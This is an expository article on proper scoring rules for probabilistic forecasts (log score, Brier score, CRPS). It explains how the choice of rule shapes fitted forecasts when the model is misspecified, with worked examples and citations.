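# Choosing a Scoring Rule for Probabilistic Forecasts When the Model Is Misspecified

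## Probabilistic forecasts, proper scoring rules and wrong models

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a probability distribution over next year's inflation rate. A scoring rule gives the forecast a numerical score once the outcome is known. Forecasters use scoring rules to compare forecasts, and to fit models by finding the parameter values whose forecasts would have scored best on past data. If the model is correct, the choice of rule matters little, because with enough data all the good rules lead to the same forecast. But most models are wrong in some respect, and then the forecast depends partly on the rule used to fit the model.

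### The predictive distribution

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution a forecaster states for an outcome not yet seen. A Bayesian forecaster builds it from a model with unknown parameters, written θ. For each value of θ the model gives a probability for the data, p(data | θ), which statisticians call the likelihood. The forecaster adds a prior, p(θ), which expresses beliefs about θ before any data come in. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the updated beliefs about θ:

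p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

The forecast is an average over the posterior. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, write it as

p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | θ, data) p(θ | data) dθ

Suppose that, after seeing the data, a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. The predictive probability of rain is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. For realistic models the integral rarely has a closed-form solution, so forecasters simulate many values of θ from the posterior and average the corresponding forecasts.

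This averaging accounts for uncertainty about θ but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, since the likelihood and the forecast for each θ both come from that model. A forecaster who is unsure of the model can also average over several models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Martin and colleagues state that the listed models are then "assumed to span the model space".

### Scoring a forecast

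We write P for the forecast, y for the outcome and S(P, y) for the score, with higher scores being better throughout. Conventions vary in the literature. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats them as penalties. Formulas that treat scores as penalties need a minus sign to match our convention.

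One outcome reveals little about a forecast, so the theory works with averages. If outcomes really come from a distribution Q, the expected score of stating P is

S(P, Q) = the average of S(P, Y) when Y is drawn from Q

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true distribution Q gives the best expected score, so that S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes Q and wants the highest expected score should state Q.

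Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who states 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who states 1 averages 0.7. The rule is improper because it rewards exaggeration. Another simple rule gives one point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and zero otherwise. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because every stated probability above 0.5 has the same average score of 0.7. It therefore cannot distinguish a correct forecast of 0.7 from an overconfident one of 0.99.

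Three strictly proper rules come up again and again. The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or for a continuous quantity the density, that the forecast gave to the observed outcome:

LogS(P, y) = log p(y)

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events. With p the stated probability and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

Brier(p, y) = −(p − y)²

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to numerical outcomes such as temperature. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to values at or below x, and let 1{x ≥ y} be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed outcome y. Then

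CRPS(P, y) = −∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every threshold x. It is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals minus the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery also give an equivalent form, ½E|X − X′| − E|X − y|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. This form is useful for Bayesian forecasts, which are often available only as simulated draws. The CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

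The log score depends only on the density at the exact value that occurred, whereas the CRPS also gives credit for probability placed close to that value.

The Brier score is the oldest of the three. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau to remove forecasters' temptation to shade their forecasts to suit the scoring system. His version summed the penalty over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are twice as large as those of the modern form. The log score goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, and Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, credits Good with the proof that it is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel name John McCarthy as the first to state the general concept of propriety clearly, in 1956. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports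 his actual subjective probabilities.

### A small calculation

Take again an event with true probability 0.7, and three forecasters who state 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. The expected log score of stating p is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), and the expected Brier score is −0.7(1 − p)² − 0.3p². With natural logarithms:

| Stated probability | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.210 |
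| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.250 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 |

Stating 0.7 scores best in both columns because both rules are strictly proper. By the Brier score, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally bad, since both are 0.2 away from the truth. By the log score, 0.9 is clearly worse. It leaves a probability of only 0.1 for the event not happening, although the event fails to happen three times in ten, and the logarithm falls steeply as a probability nears zero. Two strictly proper rules can therefore agree on the best forecast but rank the others differently.

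### Entropy and divergence

Each proper rule also defines two other quantities. The first is the expected score of the best possible forecast, S(Q, Q), which Gneiting and Raftery call the generalised entropy. It depends only on how predictable the outcome is. When higher scores are better, it is largest for the most predictable outcomes, whereas entropy in the usual sense is smallest for them.

The second is the divergence, the expected score a forecaster loses by stating P when the truth is Q:

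d(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q)

The divergence is never negative for a proper rule, and for a strictly proper rule it is zero only when P = Q. In the calculation above, a forecast of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.154 under the log score and 0.040 under the Brier score, while a forecast of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.082 under the log score and 0.040 under the Brier score.

The table below gives both quantities for the three rules. The stated and true probabilities (or densities) are p and q, and the cumulative distribution functions of the forecast and the truth are F_P and F_Q. For a continuous outcome, the sums in the first row become integrals.

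| Rule | Entropy, S(Q, Q) | Divergence, d(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | Σ q log q | Σ q log(q/p) |
| Brier score | −q(1 − q) | (p − q)² |
| CRPS | −∫ F_Q(1 − F_Q) dx | ∫ (F_P − F_Q)² dx |

The divergence of the log score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so exchanging forecast and truth generally changes its value. The divergence of the Brier score is a squared distance between probabilities, and that of the CRPS is a squared distance between cumulative distribution functions.

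These three rules are a small sample. For a yes-or-no event, take any smooth, strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one whose graph curves upward everywhere, and set

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p)

The result is a strictly proper rule whose entropy is G. Choosing G(p) = p² − p gives the Brier score, and G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the log score. Border notes that McCarthy stated a general version of this result in 1956 without proof, and later authors proved it. There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules, including some that put extra weight on a region of interest or limit the influence of outliers. Propriety alone gives no reason to pick one over another, so any argument for the log score has to rest on other grounds.

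### When no candidate is true

A model family is a set of distributions P_θ, one for each value of θ. It is misspecified if it does not contain the distribution Q that generates the data.

Bayesian statisticians distinguish two assumptions about a set of candidate models. With a closed set (M-closed), the forecaster assumes that one of the candidates is true but does not know which. With an open set (M-open), the forecaster accepts that none of them is true. In a closed set, a posterior probability of 0.8 for a model is the probability that this model generated the data. Bayes' theorem still produces such a number in an open set, but it cannot have that meaning because none of the candidates generated the data. Ordinary model averaging treats the set as closed. Adding candidates to an open set may bring in models closer to the truth, but the set stays open unless one of them is true.

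Now define the best-fitting parameter under a rule S as the value with the highest expected score:

θ_S = the θ that maximises S(P_θ, Q) = the θ that minimises d(P_θ, Q)

The two descriptions agree because S(Q, Q) does not depend on θ.

Suppose first that the family contains the truth, so that Q = P_θ₀ for some θ₀. Then d(P_θ₀, Q) = 0 under every proper rule, and under a strictly proper rule every other distribution in the family has a positive divergence. Every strictly proper rule therefore gives θ_S = θ₀, as long as different parameter values give different distributions. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the parameter with the highest average score on a sample approaches θ₀ as the sample grows, and that maximum likelihood is the special case in which the rule is the log score. The choice of rule still matters somewhat, because in a finite sample different rules give different estimates,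 and some are much easier to compute than others.

If the family is instead misspecified, no member has zero divergence from the true distribution, and the best-fitting parameter is the one with the smallest divergence. Each scoring rule has its own divergence, so the best-fitting parameter can differ between rules even when they are all proper.

Even a family with two members shows this. The event still has probability 0.7, but the only candidates are 0.5 and 0.88. The log score's divergences are 0.082 for 0.5 and 0.115 for 0.88, so its best-fitting value is 0.5. The Brier score's divergences are 0.040 and 0.032, so its best-fitting value is 0.88. Averaging over the posterior helps only at first. A Bayesian who starts with equal belief in the two candidates forecasts 0.69, which is nearly right. But for independent observations the likelihood is the exponential of the total log score, so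 as data accumulate, the posterior shifts towards the candidate with the better log score and the forecast approaches 0.5.

The same thing happens in smooth families. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives, for a single parameter θ,

Log score: ∫ [q(y) − p_θ(y)] × ∂ log p_θ(y)/∂θ dy = 0

CRPS: ∫ [F_Q(y) − F_θ(y)] × ∂F_θ(y)/∂θ dy = 0

The bracket in each line is the difference between the true distribution and the model. If the model family contains the true distribution, this difference is zero everywhere at θ₀, so both equations hold there. Otherwise, some difference remains at every θ, and each equation holds only when the positive and negative parts cancel after weighting. Because the two equations use different weights, they generally have different solutions.

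For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ and an adjustable centre μ, the best-fitting μ under the log score is the mean of the outcome Y. Under the CRPS it is the median of Y + σZ, where Z is independent standard normal noise. If Y follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail, and σ = 1, the log score gives μ = 1 and the CRPS gives μ of about 0.88. If the true distribution is symmetric, the mean of Y equals the median of Y + σZ, so both rules choose the same centre even when the truth is far from normal. The two rules can therefore disagree when the model is wrong, and how much they disagree depends on how it is wrong.

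A larger sample does not close the gap, because each estimate converges to its own θ_S. The same problem arises when the forecasts do not all come from one family. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They consider this unavoidable and conclude that the rule has to suit the application, because it determines when one imperfect forecast counts as better than another.

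## Why the log score is the default, and when to keep it

*Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) describes the log score as by far the most common choice, and treats it as a fallback for forecasters whose application supplies no loss function. There are also good arguments for using it. Bayesian model comparison already uses the log score, whether or not the forecaster thinks of it that way. The score depends only on the probability given to what happened, it can be interpreted in terms of information and betting returns, and it makes the best use of the data when the model is correct. Each argument relies on assumptions, and a wrong model weakens some of the arguments more than others.

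### The marginal likelihood is a total log score

Bayesians compare models through the marginal likelihood, the probability or density that a model gave to all the data before seeing any of it:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

The chain rule of probability splits this into a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a predictive distribution, already averaged over the current posterior, evaluated at the next outcome. Taking logarithms gives

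log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the total log score of a forecaster who predicts each outcome from the ones before it.

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. Model A fixes the probability of heads at 0.5, so it gives the sequence a probability of 1/8. Model B starts with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. Its successive forecasts of heads are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so it gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. The values 1/8 and 1/12 are the models' marginal likelihoods. Their ratio, 1.5, is the Bayes factor in favour of A, and its logarithm is A's total log score minus B's.

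Posterior odds are prior odds times the Bayes factor. With equal prior probabilities, A has posterior probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. Bayesian model averaging uses these as weights. B now forecasts heads with probability 0.6, so the averaged forecast is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. In general, each model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total log score, so one model usually gets nearly all the weight when the data series is long.

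The total also does not depend on the order of the data. If the tails had come first, B would have given the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the product would still be 1/12. B's total Brier score, by contrast, is −0.924 for the first order and −0.944 for the second. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, call a score coherent if it is free of this kind of dependence. They prove that, for a model that learns by Bayes' theorem, the log score is the only coherent choice within a broad class of predictive scores. They also show that the log marginal likelihood equals a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible size of the held-out set, each averaged over all held-out sets of that size.

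The chain rule holds whether or not the model is correct. But when the true model isn't among the candidates, the marginal likelihood is only one of many predictive scores the forecaster could use. The coherence result doesn't single it out, because that result assumes updating with the likelihood. Fong and Holmes advise a forecaster who cares about a different loss to update with that loss and use the matching score. So their argument is for updating and scoring by the same criterion, which supports the log score only if the forecaster updated with the likelihood.

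The total log score is also sensitive to the prior, because it includes the earliest predictions, which come almost entirely from the prior. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 observations from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 1 on the coefficients, the line had a higher log marginal likelihood than the constant, −156.26 against −158.82. With a variance of 10,000, the line's fell to −160.81 and the constant scored highest. When they trained the models on 10% of the data before scoring began, the line scored highest under every prior they tried.

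### Locality

A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on the probability, or density, that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. The CRPS is not local, because it uses the whole cumulative distribution. The Brier score is not local either when there are three or more outcomes, because it also adds up the squared probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen.

With three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is local. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966) while studying tests in which students state probabilities for the possible answers. The other standard reference is Bernardo (1979), *Expected Information as Expected Utility*.

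The proof is short. Let the outcomes have true probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, and let f(x) be the score when the forecast gave probability x to what happened. A forecaster who states x₁, x₂ and x₃ has the expected score

q₁f(x₁) + q₂f(x₂) + q₃f(x₃)

The stated probabilities must sum to 1, so a small increase in x₁ has to come out of x₂ or x₃. If the rule is proper, stating the truth is optimal, and a tiny shift of probability away from the truth cannot change the expected score to first order. Shifting between the first and third outcomes gives

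q₁f′(q₁) = q₃f′(q₃)

and every other pair gives a similar equation. These equations must hold for every possible set of true probabilities, which forces x f′(x) to be the same constant c for all x between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = c/x, so f(x) = c log x plus a constant.

This version assumes that f is differentiable, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the result holds without that assumption. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) allows an extra term that depends only on the outcome. This term is the same for every forecast, so it never affects a comparison between forecasts.

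The theorem fails for two outcomes. Probability can then shift only between q and 1 − q, so the condition becomes q f′(q) = (1 − q) f′(1 − q). The Brier score meets it because, with f(x) = −(1 − x)², both sides equal 2q(1 − q). Every rule for a yes-or-no event is local, since the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. Locality is therefore no reason to choose the log score over the Brier score for a forecast of whether it will rain.

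A looser definition lets in more rules. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, allow the score to depend also on derivatives of the density at the observed outcome. They find proper rules of this kind for every even order of derivative and none for odd orders. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which for a single numerical outcome is

S(P, y) = −(log p)″(y) − ½[(log p)′(y)]²

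The Hyvärinen score depends on the density p only through derivatives of log p. Multiplying p by a constant leaves these unchanged, so the forecaster can compute the score without knowing the normalising constant, which the log score requires. Parry and colleagues give the example of a normal variable with variance 1 and unknown mean, where each value x enters the sample with probability k(x). The maximum likelihood estimate of the mean usually has no closed form, but minimising the average Hyvärinen score gives the estimate as the average of x − (log k)′(x).

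### Information and betting returns

In information theory, an outcome that had probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. The base-2 log score is therefore minus the number of bits the forecaster learns from the outcome. McCutcheon explains the unit with a game in which a player finds a number between 1 and 1,024 by asking ten questions. Each answer halves the remaining candidates and so provides one bit. A weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/4 learns two bits if it rains and about 0.4 bits if it stays dry. The fewer bits the forecaster learns on average, the more information the forecast already contained.

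Differences in log score are just as easy to interpret. If one forecaster leads another by an average of one bit per forecast, the first gave the actual outcomes twice as much probability, as a geometric average. Differences in CRPS have no comparable interpretation in terms of probability.

Bernardo suggested that a scientist who has no clear idea what an experiment's results will be worth should choose the design with the most expected information. He showed that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, under a constraint on the utility function that he considered reasonable. This is a good argument for the log score only when nobody knows how the results will be used.

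The betting interpretation is more concrete. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from a forecast R, so that a winning stake on outcome y pays 1/r(y) per unit. A gambler with forecast P divides all of his wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities under P, a strategy known as Kelly betting. When y occurs, his wealth is multiplied by p(y)/r(y), so

log growth = log p(y) − log r(y)

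If a gambler bets to maximize expected log wealth under their stated probability, their average gain in log wealth per bet is the difference between their expected log score and the bookmaker's. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the bookmaker offers even odds. A gambler who states 0.7 gains an average of 0.082 in log wealth per bet, so their wealth typically grows by about 8.6% per bet. A gambler who states 0.9 typically loses about 7% per bet, even though that forecast has the same expected Brier score as the bookmaker's 0.5.

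The result depends on the gambler reinvesting everything and caring about long-run growth. A gambler who places a fixed small stake each time gains and loses in proportion to the stake, and has no special reason to use a logarithm. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, defends the log score but concedes that a gambler in a Kelly contest could write down the growth rate as a utility function and evaluate forecasts with that directly. Du relies more on the interpretation in bits, because it doesn't require a particular decision.

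### Efficiency when the model is correct

With a correct model, some strictly proper rules reach the true parameter with fewer data than others. Write s for the derivative of the score S(P_θ, Y) with respect to a single parameter θ. Under the usual regularity conditions, the estimate that maximises the average score has a variance of roughly V/n, where

V = Var(s) / (E[∂s/∂θ])²

with both moments taken at the true θ. The log score gives the smallest possible V, the inverse of the Fisher information. This is the classical optimality of maximum likelihood, to which Waghmare and Ziegel attribute much of the method's historical success. Parry and colleagues note that estimates from other proper rules are typically consistent but not necessarily efficient.

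The loss can be small. For a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, fitting the centre by the log score gives the sample mean, which has variance σ²/n. For the CRPS, s is proportional to 2Φ(z) − 1, where z is the standardised outcome and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula then gives a variance of (π/3)σ²/n, so fitting by the CRPS takes about 5% more observations to reach the same precision. The loss can be much larger for other models or rules.

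Of the arguments for the log score, efficiency weakens most when the model is wrong. The log-score estimate then converges to the parameter with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and fast convergence is little help to someone who needs a different parameter.

### The case for ignoring what did not happen

The uniqueness theorem shows which rule is local, but not why a rule should be local. McCutcheon illustrates why with an example. Someone tosses a coin that may be biased. If it lands heads, the experiment stops. If it lands tails, they roll a die that may also be biased and record whether it shows a six. Amy gives probabilities of 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and no six. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Both gave heads the same probability, yet the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is −0.14 for Amy and −0.135 for Beatrice.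 Amy does worse because of the probabilities she gave to the results of a die roll that never happened.

Du's complaint about non-local rules is that they can rank a forecast lower even when it gave the outcome far more probability. He calls a rule "implausible" if this can happen however large the ratio of the two probabilities, and shows that the CRPS and several other well-known rules are implausible. A simplified version of his CRPS example uses two forecasts, each with two separate blocks of uniform density:

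- Forecast A puts half its probability between −1.5 and −0.5, and half between 0.5 and 1.5.
- Forecast B has the same shape but sits one unit to the right, with blocks from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5.

Suppose the outcome is 0, where A gave zero density and B gave a density of 0.5. A still gets the better CRPS, −0.417 against −0.542 for B. For a given forecast, the CRPS is best when the outcome falls at the median, even if the forecast has a hole there. Du points out that if the outcomes cluster tightly around 0 and the forecaster can only move a two-humped forecast left or right, fitting with the CRPS centres the hole on the data.

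The example also qualifies the usual statement that the CRPS rewards probability close to the outcome. B had half its probability within 0.5 of the outcome and A had none, but all of A's probability was within 1.5, compared with only half of B's. The CRPS depends on distances across the whole forecast, and a cluster near the outcome does not make up for a second one far away.

Du's other objection is that a change of scale can change how the CRPS ranks two forecasts. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one implies a forecast of the other. Converting from speed to power multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels in the difference between their log scores. In Du's example, however, the CRPS ranking flips for observed speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9 when the forecaster scores power instead of speed. This is inconvenient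 if the choice of units is arbitrary. But for a grid operator who pays for errors in power, it is reasonable for the ranking to depend on whether the errors are in power or in speed.

### Football and the near miss

The dispute has been liveliest over football, where the outcomes have an order: a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In 2012 Constantinou and Fenton argued that a forecast should earn credit for a near miss, and recommended the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ordered categories. For a match that ends in a home win, it equals −[(1 − p_home)² + p_away²]. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes their argument and reproduces their examples. The most contentious has two forecasts of a match that the home side wins:

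| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.562 | −0.304 | −0.195 |
| β | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.511 | −0.240 | −0.200 |

Constantinou and Fenton preferred α, partly because it would have helped a gambler who bet against an away win. It gave that bet a 90% chance of success, while β gave it 80%. Wheatcroft replies that one match cannot show which forecast is better, because that depends on the true probabilities. Even if a home win had been certain, the ranked probability score would favour α, rewarding it for putting probability on an impossible draw. For the gambler's bet, Wheatcroft would add the home and draw probabilities and score the resulting yes-or-no forecast separately. This is sensible, but it implies that the right score depends on the bet.

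Wheatcroft then ran two simulations. In each, one forecasting system always gave the true probabilities and the other gave different ones, and he counted how often each rule gave the correct system the better score over a limited number of matches. The first simulation used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs of forecasts, and the second used probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds on English league matches. The log score generally did best. When the two systems were very similar, the Brier score came second and the ranked probability score last.

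Theory predicts this, because the difference between the two total log scores is the log likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no test between two fully specified distributions is more powerful than the likelihood ratio test. The simulations are therefore good evidence for the log score when one of the candidates is exactly right. They don't address the case where every candidate is wrong, which Wheatcroft leaves to future work.

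The best argument for crediting near misses is that people use forecasts to make decisions, and those decisions also depend on the probabilities of outcomes that don't end up happening. Suppose two forecasters give the same probability to a bakery selling exactly 100 loaves tomorrow. One puts the rest of the probability between 90 and 110, the other between 0 and 20. If the bakery sells 100, their log scores are equal. But the baker had to decide how much to bake before knowing the outcome, and following the second forecast would have left the shelves almost empty.

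This does not refute McCutcheon's example. Amy's view of the die was irrelevant because nobody acted on it and the toss revealed nothing about it. Du accepts that a forecaster should use the utility function when a practical objective supplies one. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they suit different uses of a forecast. Locality suits a forecast that records beliefs. Credit for near misses is appropriate when the forecast guides an action and larger errors do more harm.

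### When to stay with the log score

The case for keeping the log score is clearest when the model fits well in every respect that matters to the user. Fitting with any strictly proper rule then leads to nearly the same forecast, and the log score usually gets there with the least data. A forecaster can also keep the log score when the use is unknown or the users are many and varied, as with a published forecast that some readers will bet on, others will convert to different units, and others will combine with new evidence by Bayes' theorem. And if the user's payoff is logarithmic, as in Kelly betting, the log score is the right rule even for a badly wrong model.

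To use the log score, the forecaster also needs a density that can be computed, which simulated draws alone do not supply, and must be able to defend very small probabilities. McCutcheon quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that there is seldom a good theoretical reason to state 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, though the log score treats the difference as large. McCutcheon replies that the penalty is only about 40 bits even when an event given a one-in-a-trillion probability occurs, and that someone who states a probability of zero deserves an infinite penalty, having in theory agreed to bet any amount against the event. This reply works if the forecaster chose the small probability deliberately, but is less convincing if the number is a by-product of a normal distribution chosen for convenience.

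If the user's loss is known and the model is visibly wrong where that loss is large, choosing the log score needs a new justification. Even then, the log score is worth reporting alongside a rule tailored to the loss. Du himself recommends only that evaluations always include the log score.

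## How the log score misleads when the model is wrong

Log-score fitting and ordinary Bayesian updating both lead to the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. When the model is wrong, that member can be a poor forecast for most purposes, because the KL divergence depends heavily on outcomes to which the forecast assigns very little density.

### Where Bayesian updating settles

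The posterior is the prior times the exponential of the total log score. Write θ_KL for the best-fitting parameter under the log score, and compare it with any other value θ. After n independent observations, the ratio of their posterior densities is roughly

p(θ | data) / p(θ_KL | data) ≈ [p(θ) / p(θ_KL)] × exp(−n[d(P_θ, Q) − d(P_θ_KL, Q)])

The prior ratio stays fixed while the exponential shrinks towards zero, so the posterior concentrates on θ_KL. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) traces this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. The forecaster becomes increasingly certain of θ_KL, although no value of θ generated the data. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) concludes that a prior on a wrong model makes sense only as a belief about where the KL-closest parameter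 lies. The forecaster needs a different update to make the posterior concentrate on another parameter.

The KL divergence averages log(q/p), which has no upper limit as the forecast density p falls towards zero. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ does slightly worse on average under the log score than a forecast of 0.19, even though the first is off by about 0.01 and the second by 0.18. Their KL divergences are 0.174 and 0.169, while their Brier divergences are 0.0001 and 0.0324.

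### A normal model with a few wild outcomes

Suppose that 95% of outcomes come from N(0, 1) and the other 5% from N(0, 10²), as with an instrument that occasionally malfunctions. The forecaster's model is N(0, s²), and the forecaster can choose only s.

The expected log score is

−½ log(2π) − log s − E[Y²]/(2s²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s² = E[Y²] = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so s ≈ 2.44. The wild outcomes contribute 5 of the 5.95, and the most extreme 1% of all outcomes, those beyond ±12.8, contribute more than half of the total.

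For the CRPS, use the form ½E|X − X′| − E|X − Y|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a mean absolute value of σ√(2/π). The difference X − X′ has standard deviation s√2, while X − Y has variance s² + 1 in 95% of cases and s² + 100 in the rest. The expected CRPS is therefore

s/√π − √(2/π) × [0.95√(s² + 1) + 0.05√(s² + 100)]

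and its derivative is zero when

0.95s/√(s² + 1) + 0.05s/√(s² + 100) = 1/√2

The left side rises with s, so the only solution is s ≈ 1.10. At that value the first term is about 0.702 and the second only 0.005, so the wild outcomes barely affect the fit.

A nominal 50% interval is ±0.674s, which is ±1.65 for the log-score fit. It contains 90.0% of the ordinary outcomes and 13.1% of the wild ones, so it covers 0.95 × 0.900 + 0.05 × 0.131 ≈ 86% of all outcomes. A nominal 99% interval is ±2.576s, which is ±2.82 for the CRPS fit. It misses 0.5% of the ordinary outcomes and 77.8% of the wild ones, or about 4.3% of all outcomes.

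| | Truth | Log-score fit, s = 2.44 | CRPS fit, s = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 50% interval | ±0.71 | ±1.65 | ±0.74 |
| Outcomes inside it | 50% | 86% | 52% |
| Central 99% interval | ±12.8 | ±6.3 | ±2.8 |
| Outcomes outside it | 1% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Expected log score | −1.67 | −2.31 | −3.49 |
| Expected CRPS | −0.904 | −1.033 | −0.908 |

Each fit scores better than the other under the rule used to fit it. The CRPS fit is nearly right in the centre and far too narrow in the tails, yet its expected CRPS is within 0.004 of the best possible, so the score barely reflects the problem. The log-score fit is much too wide in the centre and still too narrow in the tails, though less so than the CRPS fit, because no normal distribution can match both the centre and the tails of the true distribution.

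The narrower fit has the higher log score when the outcome is within 1.55 of zero, which happens 84% of the time, but its lead is never more than 0.80. At an outcome of 20, it scores 132 lower than the wider fit, which cancels at least 165 of those leads. About one outcome in 440 is larger than 20 in absolute value. Under the CRPS, the narrower fit is behind by only 0.76 at an outcome of 20.

For many decisions, the total variation distance measures the damage better. It is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Jewson and colleagues point out that if this distance is at most ε and the user's utility always lies between 0 and 1, acting on the forecast loses at most 2ε in expected utility. Here the distance from the truth is about 0.05 for the CRPS fit and 0.39 for the log-score fit, while the KL divergences are 1.82 and 0.64, respectively. A small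 KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but a large KL divergence can also occur when the distance is small. Choosing by log score can therefore rule out a forecast that would have served every user with a bounded utility well. The 2ε bound does not apply to users whose losses have no limit.

Jewson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with even less contamination. They drew 1,000 observations, 99% from N(0, 1) and 1% from N(5, 5²), and fitted a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. With unlimited data, fitting by the log score would give a standard deviation of 1.22. In their sample, the ordinary Bayesian forecast fitted the main 99% poorly to allow for the rest. Updates based on three other divergences matched the 99% well, but a fourth, based on the Hellinger divergence, gave a forecast that was too narrow even for that 99%. They attribute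 this to poor efficiency in small samples, a drawback that more robust divergences can have.

### Penalties and rewards without limit

The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, warns about extreme probabilities. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. The move improves the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below about 0.4%.

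The tiny probabilities that a model assigns depend heavily on its mathematical form. A standard normal density and a Student t density with four degrees of freedom differ by less than 13% anywhere within one unit of the centre. But if the outcome is 10, the normal forecast scores −50.9 and the t forecast scores −9.1. One such outcome can determine which of two models scores better, even if they are almost indistinguishable on ordinary data.

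Metaculus limits the log score's penalty by adding a uniform density of 0.01 to every continuous forecast, which keeps the score above about −4.6. Simply cutting off the score at that level would make the rule improper, because a forecaster who thinks an event has a 0.5% probability could state zero, score no worse if it happened, and gain by moving that probability to other outcomes.

Because densities have no upper limit, a forecaster can improve the log score on rounded data without predicting the weather any better. Suppose a weather service records temperatures in whole degrees. A forecaster takes a smooth density several degrees wide and moves 10% of its probability into narrow normal spikes at the whole degrees, in proportion to the original density. If each spike has a standard deviation of 0.001 degrees, the density at every recorded value rises about 41-fold and the log score improves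 by 3.7 per forecast. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ degrees, the improvement is 10.6. The CRPS hardly changes in either case.

Testing on new data does not reveal this trick. A spike on a single past observation usually stops improving the score when new data arrive, but spikes on whole degrees keep improving it because the new temperatures are also whole degrees.

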